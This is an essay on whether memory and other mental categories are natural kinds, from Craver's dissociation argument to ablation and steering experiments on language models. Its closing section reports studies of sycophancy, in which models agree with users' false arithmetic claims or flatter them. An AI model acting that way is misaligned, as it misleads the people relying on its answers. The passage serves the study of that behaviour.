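Craver uses the term *realiser* for whatever in a system gives it a property or ability. For instance, the alignment of the electrons' spins in a magnet is the realiser of its pull on iron. He reconstructs the argument for dividing memory as follows.

1. Brain damage or an experiment can disrupt declarative memory and procedural memory independently.
2. If two phenomena can break down independently, they have distinct realisers.
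3. Declarative and procedural memory therefore have distinct realisers.
4. Each instance of a natural kind has exactly one realiser. If a supposed instance has two, there are really two kinds.
5. Declarative and procedural memory are therefore distinct kinds.

Craver calls the principle in step 4 *No Dissociable Realization*, or NDR. He thinks neuroscientists commonly rely on it and rarely state it.

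There is good evidence that memory systems can be disrupted independently. Craver relies mainly on H.M., whose case provides half of that evidence. Studies of Parkinson's disease and of rats provide the other half, though this half is less secure in people.

The inference from independent disruption to distinct realisers is weaker. Plaut's network showed a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words, although both kinds of word used all of its connections. This result is a counterexample to the inference, though Craver cites it for a different point, that two kinds might share one realiser. Requiring more evidence can repair the inference. Schacter and Tulving required several types of dissociation and an account of what each system does, so a single pair of patients would not be enough.

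"Distinct" is also ambiguous. In what Craver calls clear cases, each realiser includes some parts that are irrelevant to explaining the other activity. By that standard, almost any two tasks would qualify. If recalling a story uses components A, B and C and recognising a face uses B and D, they have distinct realisers, and under NDR they would be two kinds. If "distinct" meant having no parts in common, NDR would hardly ever split a kind, because even tracing a star in a mirror and memorising a picture both require the visual cortex. Neuroscientists work somewhere between these extremes, but the argument includes no criterion for choosing where.

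Whether NDR applies to memory also depends on what counts as one instance of memory. Many philosophers think a kind can survive *multiple realisation*, in which different instances have different realisers, as when one clock has a pendulum and another a quartz crystal. NDR is about *dissociable realisation*, in which a single instance has two realisers. A person's memory as a whole, the faculty psychologists had in mind before 1957, has two, but a single recollection of lunch or a single tracing of the star does not obviously have two. Someone who thinks of memory as a type of act could therefore accept every finding about H.M. and still say that people remember in two ways, as clocks keep time in two ways.

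Under NDR, two realisers are enough reason to split a kind, but Craver leaves open whether finding one realiser behind several kinds is a reason to merge them, as might have happened with rusting, burning and breathing. He also allows for other reasons to split. Researchers often separate abilities on behavioural evidence alone, and he points out that the distinction between declarative and procedural memory is older than H.M.'s case. Ryle had separated knowing how from knowing that four years before Scoville operated. For Craver, the brain evidence seemed to remove any remaining doubt. But in 1962 the case for two kinds of memory rested on a difference in behaviour and one missing mechanism, rather than on two known mechanisms.

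### Kidneys, mice and the self

Craver compares the memory argument with one that the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran made in *Phantoms in the Brain* (1998). A circle looks up to 30 per cent larger among small circles than among large ones. Salvatore Aglioti and colleagues replaced the middle circle with a poker chip and asked people to reach for it. Despite the illusion, their finger and thumb opened to the right width. Ramachandran also drew on the case of D.F., a woman whose brain was damaged by carbon monoxide poisoning. She cannot recognise objects by their shape, but she can put a letter through a slot without error. The poisoning damaged a pathway for recognising objects and spared one for guiding movement.

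Ramachandran concluded that conscious seeing and visually guided action have separate mechanisms, that no single entity in the brain corresponds to the self, and that the self is therefore an illusion. His reasoning has the same form as the argument about memory, and Craver thinks the evidence is at least as strong, but Craver resists the conclusion. Researchers use the concept of the self to study topics such as body awareness, autobiographical memory and recognising oneself in a mirror. Craver asks why the self cannot simply be the bundle of capacities that Ramachandran describes.

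NDR gives the wrong answer in plainer cases too. Biologists did not divide mice into several kinds when they discovered that a mouse contains many mechanisms. A person's two kidneys can fail separately, but they do the same job in the same way, so they perform one kind of filtering in two places. A pile of sand with grains of ten sizes still has one mass, which is the sum of the grains' masses, and the grains could be sorted in many other ways.

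Craver distinguishes entities from activities to deal with the mouse and the self. Activities, unlike entities, are things scientists can ask "how" about, such as how a sea slug becomes more sensitive after repeated shocks to its tail. The realiser of an activity includes only the parts that help to explain it, so if different sets of parts explain two performances, there were always two activities. The realiser of an entity is everything within its boundaries, and complicated entities nearly always contain many unrelated mechanisms. Declarative and procedural memory are activities, so NDR applies to them. The self, as people usually conceive of it, is an entity with many capacities, and H.M. lost one of these without losing his self.

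This protects the self from being split, but it may protect memory as well. "Memory" can mean the activity of remembering or something a person has, which can be good, bad or failing. The argument for splitting depends on the second meaning, because only a person's memory as a whole has two realisers in a single instance. In that sense, memory looks rather like the self, a bundle of capacities that usually come together. Craver could fairly answer that a faculty is a property of a person, and that he treats properties the same way as activities. But Ramachandran might then say the same about having a self.

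The case of the kidneys calls for a different restriction. Craver thinks people are willing to split a kind only if the candidates also differ in their context and history, meaning what triggers them, what role they play in the organism's life and how they came about. Declarative memories begin with a fact or an event, and people use them in conversation and reminiscence. Procedural memories come from doing things. Forms of procedural memory exist in sea slugs, and children acquire skills and habits before they can form lasting memories of events. Two kidneys do not differ in any of these ways. Craver also imagines two mechanisms that are both necessary for some activity, where neither does anything coherent without the other. Either could be disabled separately, but the remaining one would not perform a second activity that we could name.

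Requiring different triggers, roles and histories does not help with the self, because recognising objects and reaching for them also differ in these ways. The condition is also easy to meet, since remembering faces and remembering tunes have different triggers and uses. The developmental evidence is less clear than it once seemed, because babies' preference for new pictures, which some researchers had classed as priming, now looks declarative. A stricter condition could come from Sherry and Schacter's idea that separate systems evolve where two jobs need incompatible machinery. Memory for habits and memory for episodes would meet it, but memory for faces and memory for tunes probably would not.

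### What is left of memory in general

Even if the split between declarative and procedural memory is justified, the two might still be varieties of one kind, like the dingo and the domestic dog, or they might share little besides a name. In 1986 the philosopher Patricia Churchland compared the search for the neural basis of memory to a search for the principle that unites jewels such as diamonds, amber and pearls. Diamonds are crystals of carbon, amber is fossil resin and pearls grow in oysters, so they have little in common for a general science of jewels to study.

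Churchland and another philosopher, John Bickle, have used the division of memory as an example of neuroscience revising psychology. The argument is that everyday categories such as memory belong to an informal theory of the mind. Some other informal theories have been wrong, and it would be surprising if this one had the right categories from the start. Its categories should be kept where the theory fits what neuroscientists find, and changed or dropped where it fits badly.

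The history supports the claim that the category needed revision, but neuroscience deserves only part of the credit. Graf, Squire and Mandler separated priming from recollection by changing the instructions for a word test, and Cohen and Squire took their terms from computer science. The effect of the instructions would have been much less informative without the amnesic patients, but psychologists were also revising the category.

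Michaelian (2011), in *Is memory a natural kind?*, starts from Churchland's comparison and argues that memory is indeed like jewels. He accepts that there are several memory systems but points out that they might still have enough in common to form one kind. His test comes from the vision scientist David Marr, among others, who described cognitive systems at three levels: the task a system performs, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. Two sorts of memory belong to one kind only if they have something substantial in common at all three levels.

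Human memory and computer memory fail this test because only human memory has to solve the problem of what to forget, and nobody could predict the distortions of one from faults in the other. Michaelian thinks memory for facts and memory for events pass it, because both make information from the past available for present use through similar brain processes. He adds that amnesia affects both similarly, although the three young people Vargha-Khadem studied cast some doubt on that claim.

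Michaelian thinks declarative and procedural memory do not share a task, because procedural memory does not process information at all. In his example, someone remembers that the past week has been warm, infers that today is warm too, and leaves home without a sweater. Explaining this requires a stored fact that the person used in reasoning. But if someone has learned to blink at a tone, a change in the reflex pathway fully explains the blink, and saying that the pathway stores information adds nothing. Similarly, one could describe a thermometer as processing information, but its physics is enough to explain what it does.

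Michaelian makes an exception for priming, which affects what people can recognise. He tentatively groups it with declarative memory as "cognitive memory", so his main boundary differs from Squire's.

One objection to separate categories is that all learning seems to change the connections between neurons. Michaelian, following Weiskrantz, replies that neurons can change in only a few ways, so even unrelated systems may use the same ones. Reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards, is a harder case because in 2005 Daw and colleagues used it to describe both habits and deliberate planning. In their account, the habit system stores an estimate of each action's long-run reward, while the planning system works out each action's consequences when it needs them. If a reward loses its value, planning can adjust at once, but the habit persists because its stored estimate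 is out of date. Michaelian answers that the two systems compute in different ways, and that a description of the neurons might be enough to explain the habit.

This answer is not convincing. A number that summarises past rewards looks very much like stored information. And if a neural description can remove information from habits, someone could try to give one for the sweater too. Michaelian considers this worry in a note, where he suggests that what matters is whether many mental processes can use a memory, and that some of its effects make sense only if it has content. But memories differ by degree in how widely a person can use them, which makes it harder to draw a sharp line between cognitive and noncognitive memory.

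Najenson (2022), in *Memory Systems and the Mnemic Character of Procedural Memory*, rejects both parts of the contrast and argues that procedural memory has content and is flexible. The experiments partly support him if we count nondeclarative learning in general. Amnesic patients who have studied a set of dot patterns can classify new patterns, so they are doing more than repeating a fixed response. But E.P. could not sort the objects he had learned when they were all on the table together, so his learning was rigid in at least one respect. In *Different Memory Systems are Not Different Memory Kinds*, Najenson also argues more generally that systems with different locations and rates of learning can still belong to one kind.

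De Brigard (2019) describes how philosophers have used the division between memory systems to argue that knowing how and knowing that are different kinds of mental state. Michaelian makes such an argument, which would be much weaker if procedural memory turned out to have content.

The philosopher David Colaço defends a general concept of memory on other grounds, without claiming to know already that memory is a kind. He treats a broad definition of memory as a hypothesis to test while scientists are still working out which phenomena belong together. Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, quote one such definition, which covers any change in internal structure that results from experience, is specific to a stimulus and alters later responses. Sea slugs can have memories under this definition. In 2018, researchers in David Glanzman's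 laboratory took RNA from slugs that had become sensitised to shocks and injected it into untrained slugs, which then became sensitised too. On the broad definition, they had transplanted a memory. The definition is useful if it leads someone to look for comparable effects in other kinds of memory, and researchers should narrow it if they keep finding none.

Francken and colleagues also discuss Jacqueline Sullivan, who argues that neuroscientists coordinate their experiments too poorly to make good progress on such questions. Different laboratories may use one name, such as "spatial memory", for tasks with different cues, training schedules and measurements, and these tasks may depend on different mechanisms. Review articles then combine the results without mentioning the differences, so the ability they describe may not exactly match what any laboratory studied. If so, the categories partly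 reflect how researchers work. The monkey studies of amnesia are an example, because for two decades researchers used tasks that monkeys can learn as habits. But the researchers eventually found the mistake, which is some reason to be less pessimistic than Sullivan.

### Splitting a category and eliminating it

Giving up the word for a category requires much more than evidence that the category is mixed, as a similar dispute about concepts illustrates. Psychologists use "concept" for the mental representations that people rely on to recognise things, draw inferences and understand language. Most theories assumed that these were all one type. The philosopher Edouard Machery, in *Doing without Concepts*, argues that people have several types of representation for the same category. A person's knowledge of dogs might include a prototype of the typical dog, exemplars of particular dogs they have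 met, and a *theory* that explains why dogs behave as they do. Machery thinks that too few generalisations hold for all three, and that psychologists should probably abandon the notion of a concept. Löhr (2023), in *Are concepts a natural kind?*, notes that this proposal has met much opposition.

Piccinini and Scott (2006), in *Splitting Concepts*, agree that there is more than one kind of concept but divide them differently. One of their proposals separates the concepts that explain language from those that people share with babies and other animals. Machery (2006), in *How to Split Concepts*, replied that their arguments were not promising. In an online discussion of *Splitting Concepts*, Daniel Weiskopf objected that even infants use prototypes, exemplars and simple causal models, so language probably does not divide concepts into kinds.

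*Two Kinds of Concept* (Piccinini 2009) gives several reasons to think it premature to eliminate the term "concept". Psychologists may yet discover more generalisations about all concepts. It is unclear how many generalisations a kind needs, and a single important one might be enough. The replacement terms are also disputed and ambiguous, and Machery himself still writes about "concept learning" and "conceptual change".

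Weiskopf, in *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, also argues that the evidence supports several kinds of concept but not elimination. In the online discussion, he suggested that these kinds form a wider kind because some mental processes treat them all alike. For example, someone can think that a dog is hungry whether they have in mind a typical dog or one they once owned. Machery doubted that the evidence supports such processes.

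These philosophers agree that the category is mixed and disagree about what follows. The same positions are available for memory.

| Philosopher | Category | Do the varieties form a wider kind? | Should scientists keep the general word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machery | concepts | no | probably not |
| Piccinini | concepts | too early to say | yes, for now |
| Weiskopf | concepts | yes | yes |
| Michaelian | memory | no | he keeps using it, but expects no general theory |
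| Najenson | memory | different systems do not rule it out | yes |

Elimination would be justified only if findings about one variety rarely carried over to the others and better words were available. NDR shows neither. Even splitting may require more than a dissociation. Piccinini argues that people have two conceptual systems that can work independently, but he notes that both might contain the same kind of concept, much as two kidneys do the same kind of filtering. He therefore argues separately that the concepts differ.

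Michaelian's complaint about the general category of memory is fairly modest. He thinks most researchers avoid trouble by studying one system at a time, but sometimes present a theory of one system as a theory of memory as a whole. His example is John Anderson's account of memory as the management of a huge database of facts and experiences, which fits declarative memory but explains little about learning to trace a star. Researchers could avoid that confusion by writing "declarative memory" where it applies and keeping "memory" for other purposes.

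*Eliminating episodic memory* (2024) later considered whether one of the narrower categories, memory for events, is a kind in its own right. The worry is that people may use the same mechanisms to remember past events and imagine future ones, in which case episodic memory might merge with imagination. NDR does not apply here because it covers only cases where one category has two realisers.

Everyday language is a separate matter from scientific classification. In *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, Dewhurst thinks ordinary mental vocabulary is unlikely to match the brain's organisation neatly, and asks what should happen to it. One option is to replace it with scientific terms. But people use "remember" to ask whether a friend recalls a promise or can still ride a bicycle, and both questions make sense however many memory systems there are.

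### The circle between categories and mechanisms

Applying NDR requires knowing whether two mechanisms are the same. Francken, Craver and colleagues argue that nobody can decide this without first having some idea of what the mechanisms are for.

Mental capacities are constructs, so researchers need tasks to measure them. In the stop-signal task, a person presses a key on seeing, say, a face, unless a signal tells them not to. In the Simon task, a person presses a button on one side in response to something on the other. Psychologists use both to measure *response inhibition*, the ability to hold back an action, but the Simon task might instead measure how people choose between responses. Researchers can look for answers to such questions in the brain. In 2009, for example, McDermott and colleagues compared two common tests of remembering and found that recalling word lists and recalling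 childhood experiences activate partly different regions.

Whether two mechanisms count as the same depends on how much detail one ignores, because no two are exactly alike, even in the same person from one moment to the next. Francken and colleagues give the example of how expectations help the brain interpret an unclear image. Expectations might suppress the signals that match them, leaving only the unexpected ones, or they might strengthen the matching signals. Both fit the loose description of a single mechanism that uses prediction to improve perception, though in more detail they work in opposite ways. The right amount of detail depends on what one wants to explain, which again raises the question of what the capacity is.

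Researchers also have to decide where a mechanism ends. An electromagnet needs a power supply to attract iron, but the supply can be counted as part of the magnet or as a background condition. The same choice arises on a larger scale with memory, where *Memory as a cognitive kind* (Pöyhönen, 2015) considers individual brains, pairs of people who remember things together, and records outside the head. Neuroscientists usually find the relevant parts by comparing people with and without brain damage, or brain activity during a task and at rest. Both methods depend on the choice of task, but the mechanism was meant to justify that choice. Using a benchmark to find the parts of a language model responsible for "reasoning" is circular in the same way.

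This is a serious problem for NDR as a neutral test. A rule to split a kind whenever it has two mechanisms is of little use without a way to count mechanisms, and the count depends partly on the categories in dispute. Francken and colleagues still consider mechanisms relevant. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, seemed to do arithmetic but was watching for unconscious movements by his questioner. Classifying by correct answers alone would group him with people who can calculate. Observers discovered his method by testing his behaviour, but Francken and colleagues argue that knowing how differently horses and people are built also helps to justify separate categories.

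They also do not think the circle is vicious, because researchers can correct a task, a category or a mechanism on each pass. The study of temperature began with the feeling of hotness, before anyone knew what that feeling detected, and scientists gradually developed measurements and theories that improved on it. Memory research has made similar corrections. For example, more precise lesions in monkeys led Murray to question the test that had seemed to reproduce H.M.'s amnesia.

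Francken and colleagues judge progress by how well tasks, capacities and mechanisms fit together, and by whether the categories improve prediction, explanation and treatment. They draw on the philosopher Richard Boyd's advice to split a kind when a difference among its members affects what one can infer about them. Splitting too little leads to wrong predictions, and splitting too much adds useless detail. They accept that different purposes may need different classifications. *How to build a cognitive ontology* responds to the circle by proposing an approach based on experimental tasks.

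A good fit between evidence, tests and theory is not enough by itself. Before H.M. was studied, Lashley's lesion experiments, the tests of his day and the idea that memory was inseparable from intellect fitted together reasonably well. Francken and colleagues acknowledge that scientists might settle on an arrangement that is stable but worse than one nobody has yet considered. New cases are a better test, and H.M.'s improvement at mirror drawing contradicted the old view.

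### What would decide between these views

Whether memory remains a kind depends largely on whether discoveries about one variety hold for the others. One candidate is the *spacing effect*, in which practice spread over several sessions usually produces more lasting learning than the same amount done all at once. It holds for words, many motor skills and even sensitisation in sea slugs. Michaelian could reply that the effect reflects cellular changes common to all learning, which he has already said are not enough. Vaccines also often work better with a longer gap between doses, so spacing may not be specific to memory. Findings that hold for both declarative and procedural memory, but not for other lasting changes in the body, would be better evidence for a general kind.

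Tests of transfer would help decide between Michaelian and Najenson. Suppose patients with severe amnesia practise mirror drawing with one hand, and then do better with the other hand or with a new figure. A change in one fixed pathway from eye to hand could not explain this improvement, and it would be natural to say the patients had stored something about how the mirror alters movement. If their skills proved as rigid as E.P.'s choices between objects, Michaelian's contrast would look much stronger. The patients would need severe amnesia because healthy people could use declarative memory to carry a strategy from one version of the task to another.

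Sullivan's concern suggests a different check, which is whether a division survives changes in the researchers' choices. If declarative and procedural memory keep separating in new tasks, in different laboratories and at several levels of detail, the division is unlikely to be an artifact of experimental design. The broad division does fairly well by this standard, although contextual cueing and Henke's invisible word pairs suggest that consciousness may not be the right way to define it.

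Machery's proposal to eliminate the term "concept" would gain support if psychologists who wrote only about prototypes, exemplars and theories made better predictions and lost no useful generalisations. Researchers already use narrower terms for kinds of memory, so the test there is whether the word "memory" still helps anyone discover or explain something that the narrower terms would miss.

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same results, because no experiment can establish how much two things must have in common to belong to one kind. A neurologist who wants to predict the effects of an operation needs to distinguish declarative from procedural memory, but a biologist who compares how slugs, rats and people learn from experience may do better with one broad category. The pluralism that Francken and colleagues defend allows both classifications.

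## Experiments that separate capabilities inside language models

A language model predicts the next word, or part of a word, by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. In each layer, *attention heads* bring in information from earlier words, and a *feed-forward block* transforms the result. Both add their output to a running total called the *residual stream*. The model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers need a copy of the weights to disable part of a model, so these experiments use open models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the models used have between one and thirty billion weights and are far weaker than the leading commercial systems.

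### Ablation and steering

*Ablation* disables part of a network, usually by setting weights or outputs to zero. It is the closest counterpart to Scoville's operation and supports the same inference, that if a performance fails, it needed the missing part. *Steering* leaves the network intact and adds a vector to the residual stream while the model generates text, so it is more like a drug or electrical stimulation than a wound. It can show that changing the model's activity in one direction is enough to make a behaviour more or less common. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) uses both methods and compares ablation to changing a model's "hardware" and steering to changing its "software".

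Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, zeroed weights in five small models and scored 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia, the language impairment caused by brain damage. Damage to feed-forward blocks more often made the answers vague, repetitive or off-topic, while damage to attention did more harm to fluency. The combinations of symptoms mostly differed from those of human patients. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes a search for attention heads whose removal would make a model write like a patient with a chosen type of aphasia. The search succeeded in 38 of 42 attempts, but the heads for different types overlapped heavily. Searching until the output looks right also gives weaker evidence than choosing a lesion in advance, for the reason Plaut gave about selecting striking cases.

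*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) proposes using models designed without a particular component and treating its absence as a lesion. The absence is exact and easy to verify, but such a model has trained without the component and may have learned another way to perform the same function, much as a child's brain may reorganise after an early injury.

In all of these experiments, a severe ablation can spoil a model's language altogether, and a particular deficit may then be only a by-product. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) recommends increasing the damage in steps and comparing lesions that do equal harm overall. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) controls for severity by measuring how far each lesion shifts the model's next-word predictions. Roll and colleagues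 add that a damaged model may enter states that never occurred in training. They therefore treat a lesion as a stress test and do not infer from it what the damaged part normally does. Memory researchers faced a similar problem with cuts to the temporal stem in monkeys.

### Recitation, arithmetic and logic

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for the weights that a model uses to recite memorised text. Their method depends on the model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The loss has high *curvature* in a given direction if it climbs steeply when the weights move that way. Earlier work had found that the loss on individual memorised passages has high curvature, because a small change to the weights can ruin a recitation.

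Averaging curvature over many texts reverses the pattern. Each memorised passage depends on directions that hardly matter to other passages, so those directions look flat on average, while directions that many texts use stay moderately curved. Ranking a model's parts by average curvature should therefore put the parts used for general purposes at the top and those used for recitation at the bottom.

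To do this for a weight matrix W, the researchers recorded its input vector a and the gradient g of the loss at its output. They averaged aaᵀ and ggᵀ over about 20 million words and parts of words to get two matrices, A and G. Suppose vⱼ is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μⱼ, and uᵢ is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λᵢ. The component of W that reads from vⱼ and writes to uᵢ then has a curvature of roughly λᵢμⱼ. The curvature is high if text often activates the input direction and the loss is sensitive to the output direction.

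The team edited OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 32 layers. In the feed-forward blocks of layers 23, 24 and 25, they kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They then compared the edited model's accuracy with the original's.

| Task | What the model has to do | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | apply rules, for example to decide whether a logical expression is true | 95–106% |
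| Open-book facts | answer from a text it has been given | 93–99% |
| Closed-book facts | answer without a text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | solve problems that involve arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recitation | continue a memorised passage word for word | 3–16% |

The mathematics tests included GSM8K, a set of school word problems that people often cite as a measure of reasoning. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original model worked out 20, 80 and 160 and added them to get 260. The edited model wrote exactly the same steps but gave the total as 220. Some other answers differed more from the original model's, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 67.5 to 44.7 per cent.

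Task difficulty does not explain these results well. Two of the tests were about equally hard for the original model, which scored 29.2 per cent on multi-step arithmetic and 32.8 per cent on working out the order of seven objects. The edit lowered the arithmetic score by 17.6 percentage points and the ordering score by 2.4. The arithmetic test kept only 40 per cent of its original score, so the table's range for mathematics does not cover every test the team ran. The comparison for facts is even closer, because it uses the same trivia questions in both conditions. The edit reduced accuracy from 78.0 to 64.8 per cent when the model answered unaided, but only from 76.0 to 72.0 per cent when it also had the relevant Wikipedia page. This resembles Graf, Squire and Mandler's word-stem experiment, in which only the instructions changed.

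The dissociation runs in only one direction, however. Merullo and colleagues removed low-curvature components and never tried the reverse, so they have no edit that ruins logic and spares arithmetic or recitation. A rival edit in the same study uses examples of memorised text to learn which individual weights to remove. It lowered the model's score by only 2 points on multi-step arithmetic but by 18 on a test of word order, compared with 4 for the curvature edit. These losses may come from a general breakdown rather than a reverse dissociation, because the rival edit also made the model write "measure measure measure" when given memorised text, and sometimes when given ordinary text.

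The results also form a gradient. Instead of dividing the five kinds of task into two groups, one could rank them all by how much they depend on weights that few texts use. Even facts vary along this gradient. The edited model named a country's largest city, a common sort of fact, about as well as before, but its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78 per cent.

The edited model could plan the solution to the sheep problem but could not do the sum, which is still a reason to doubt that "mathematical reasoning" describes one thing. It is less clear what the model lost. The researchers say that it may have memorised arithmetic problems, or that exact calculation may need precise machinery that little else uses. They do not appeal to neuropsychology, so comparing their result with H.M.'s amnesia goes further than they did.

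### The abilities behind a benchmark score

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, started with a set of labelled abilities and tested which ones each benchmark needs. They chose ten abilities with the help of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, a classification of human intelligence, and had an AI model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. For every weight θ they calculated |θ × ∂L/∂θ|, where L is the loss on those questions, to estimate how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. For one ability at a time, they then set the highest-scoring 1.024 per cent of feed-forward weights to zero and ran the altered model on ten standard benchmarks.

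The score for each ability is the accuracy the model loses after ablation, divided by the difference between its original accuracy and chance. A score of 1 would mean ablation had reduced the model's accuracy to chance. The table shows some results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta.

| Benchmark | Usual label | Highest score | Score for the ability closest to the label |
|---|---|---|---|
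| GSM8K | mathematics | long-term knowledge, 0.091 | quantitative reasoning, 0.060 |
| LogiQA | logic | temporal and commonsense reasoning, both 0.033 | deductive reasoning, 0.019 |
| BIG-Bench Logical Deduction | logic | quantitative reasoning, 0.069 | deductive reasoning, 0.068 |
| NQ-Open | factual knowledge | spatial reasoning, 0.094 | long-term knowledge, 0.086 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks draw on several abilities and that benchmarks with similar labels draw on different ones. If so, a label such as "logic" groups together tests that require different abilities.

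The scores are too close together to show much about which abilities matter most. On GSM8K, every ablation scored between 0.044 and 0.091, and the difference between long-term knowledge and quantitative reasoning is about 2.4 percentage points of accuracy. The main results include no ablation of randomly chosen weights, which would show how much harm any damage of this size does. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The accuracies it gives for GSM8K before and after the quantitative ablation imply a score of 0.040, not the reported 0.060, and those for NQ-Open imply 0.24, not the reported 0.07.

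The method also cannot show that an ability is not a real unit, because some weights will come out in the top 1.024 per cent whatever questions the researchers write. Ten volunteers matched sample questions to the intended ability 92 per cent of the time, so people do recognise the questions as tests of those abilities. This does not show that the ten abilities are distinct inside the model. The researchers borrow from the psychology of intelligence, which classifies abilities mainly by how people's test scores correlate. They do not compare their ablations with brain damage.

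One of their examples is useful to compare with the sheep problem. A woman walks for five minutes in every hour of an eight-hour working day, and the model has to work out how many minutes she walks in five days, which is 200. After an ablation, the model multiplied eight hours by 60 to get 480 minutes, multiplied that by five to get 2,400, then multiplied by five again and answered 12,000. It did each multiplication correctly but used the wrong method, whereas Merullo's edited model used the right method but got the sum wrong. These two examples come from different models, so they are only a hint that planning and calculation can fail independently. A proper test would be to find one lesion that impairs planning and another that impairs calculation in the same model, and score the two kinds of error separately.

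### Attempts to find opposite deficits

In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) looked for a double dissociation in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. They identified components that were more active when the model recalled facts and others that were more active when it reasoned, then disabled each set.

| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
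|---|---|---|
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random, same number | −2% | −2% |

This is the right pattern, and the study includes the random control that *Benchmark Profiling* lacks. But the researchers used only 30 questions of each kind, so a 15 per cent loss is about four or five questions. Some of the reasoning questions were puzzles about unfamiliar languages, which look very different from a request for the capital of France, and the components may have responded to that difference. Other reasoning questions were too easy to be good tests. In one, the researchers told the model that Paris is in France and France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in. A model can answer that from memory. The researchers also say that later layers specialise in reasoning, but the layers they consistently classified that way were 1, 2 and 18 out of 28.

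Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. They disabled random groups of attention heads, recorded the accuracy each time, and used a regression to identify the few heads that mattered. Removing the five most important heads for GSM8K, out of 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B, lowered the model's score on that test by 41 percentage points and its average on four general benchmarks by 1 point. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five heads lowered the GSM8K score by 60 points and the general benchmarks by 1 point. Removing another five lowered the score on a programming test by 35 points and the general benchmarks by 4 points.

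These general benchmarks are multiple choice, while GSM8K requires a long written answer, so some of the loss on GSM8K may come from damage to the model's writing. Such damage cannot explain all of it, because removing the heads found with GSM8K also lowered Llama's score by 60 points on a multiple-choice test of plain arithmetic. Damage to writing is a more plausible explanation for the programming result. Showing a double dissociation between mathematics and programming would require testing programming with the mathematics heads removed, and mathematics with the programming heads removed. Bair and colleagues mainly compare each loss with results on the general benchmarks.

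Lesioning two attention heads accounts for most of Llama's drop in performance on GSM8K. Earlier research had found that one of these heads attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. The lesion may therefore have removed the ability to calculate but left much of the reasoning intact, which would be consistent with the sheep problem. A lower score on a "mathematical reasoning" benchmark would not show whether the model had lost the ability to calculate or the ability to reason.

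The team also found a few heads in the first two layers whose removal impaired almost every ability tested. Without one of them, Llama lost 81 points on mathematics, 63 on programming and 38 on the general benchmarks, and often repeated itself. A researcher who tested only mathematics would have mistaken this head for one specific to mathematics.

### Agreement and praise

Sycophancy is a behaviour, whereas a capability label describes what a system can do. A model may be able to flatter people but rarely do it. Sycophancy also has no correct performance that damage could remove, so researchers usually study it by steering, testing whether they can change one form without changing another. Evidence that "sycophancy" covers distinct behaviours shows that a familiar word for what models do can hide a division, but it is not direct evidence about capability labels such as "reasoning".

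*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares three behaviours. In *sycophantic agreement*, the model agrees with a user who says that 18 − 12 is 5, although it reliably gives 6 when asked neutrally. In *genuine agreement*, the model agrees with a user who says 6. *Sycophantic praise* is exaggerated flattery, such as telling a mathematics professor who asks about 18 − 12 that the question is brilliant.

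For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity over responses that showed the behaviour and subtracted the average over responses that did not. This gave a vector w for each layer. To steer the model, they replaced its activity h with h + αw, where α sets the strength and a negative α suppresses the behaviour. The table gives the effects averaged over all layers, in percentage points.

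| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The separation works in every direction, unlike the one produced by Merullo's edit. For the two kinds of agreement, though, the experiment's design makes the result look stronger than it is. The researchers used only questions the model could answer, so before steering it agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. A single tendency to agree could therefore produce both results. Strengthening it would increase agreement only with false claims, because agreement with true ones was already at its maximum.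 Weakening it would reduce agreement only with true claims, because agreement with false ones was already near zero. Memory tests had the same problem with task difficulty.

A harder test partly avoids the problem. On questions about common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with users' false claims in 49.8 per cent of its answers and with true claims in 6.2 per cent, so both rates could rise or fall. Steering had small but selective effects. Steering sycophantic agreement lowered it by 4.5 points in one direction and raised it by 2.9 in the other, while genuine agreement changed by no more than 0.2. Steering genuine agreement lowered it by 0.9 points in one direction and raised it by 2.9 in the other, while sycophantic agreement changed by no more than 0.9.

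The *cosine* between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the cosine between the vectors for sycophantic and genuine agreement was about 0.99. It fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and later rose again. The praise vector stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout.

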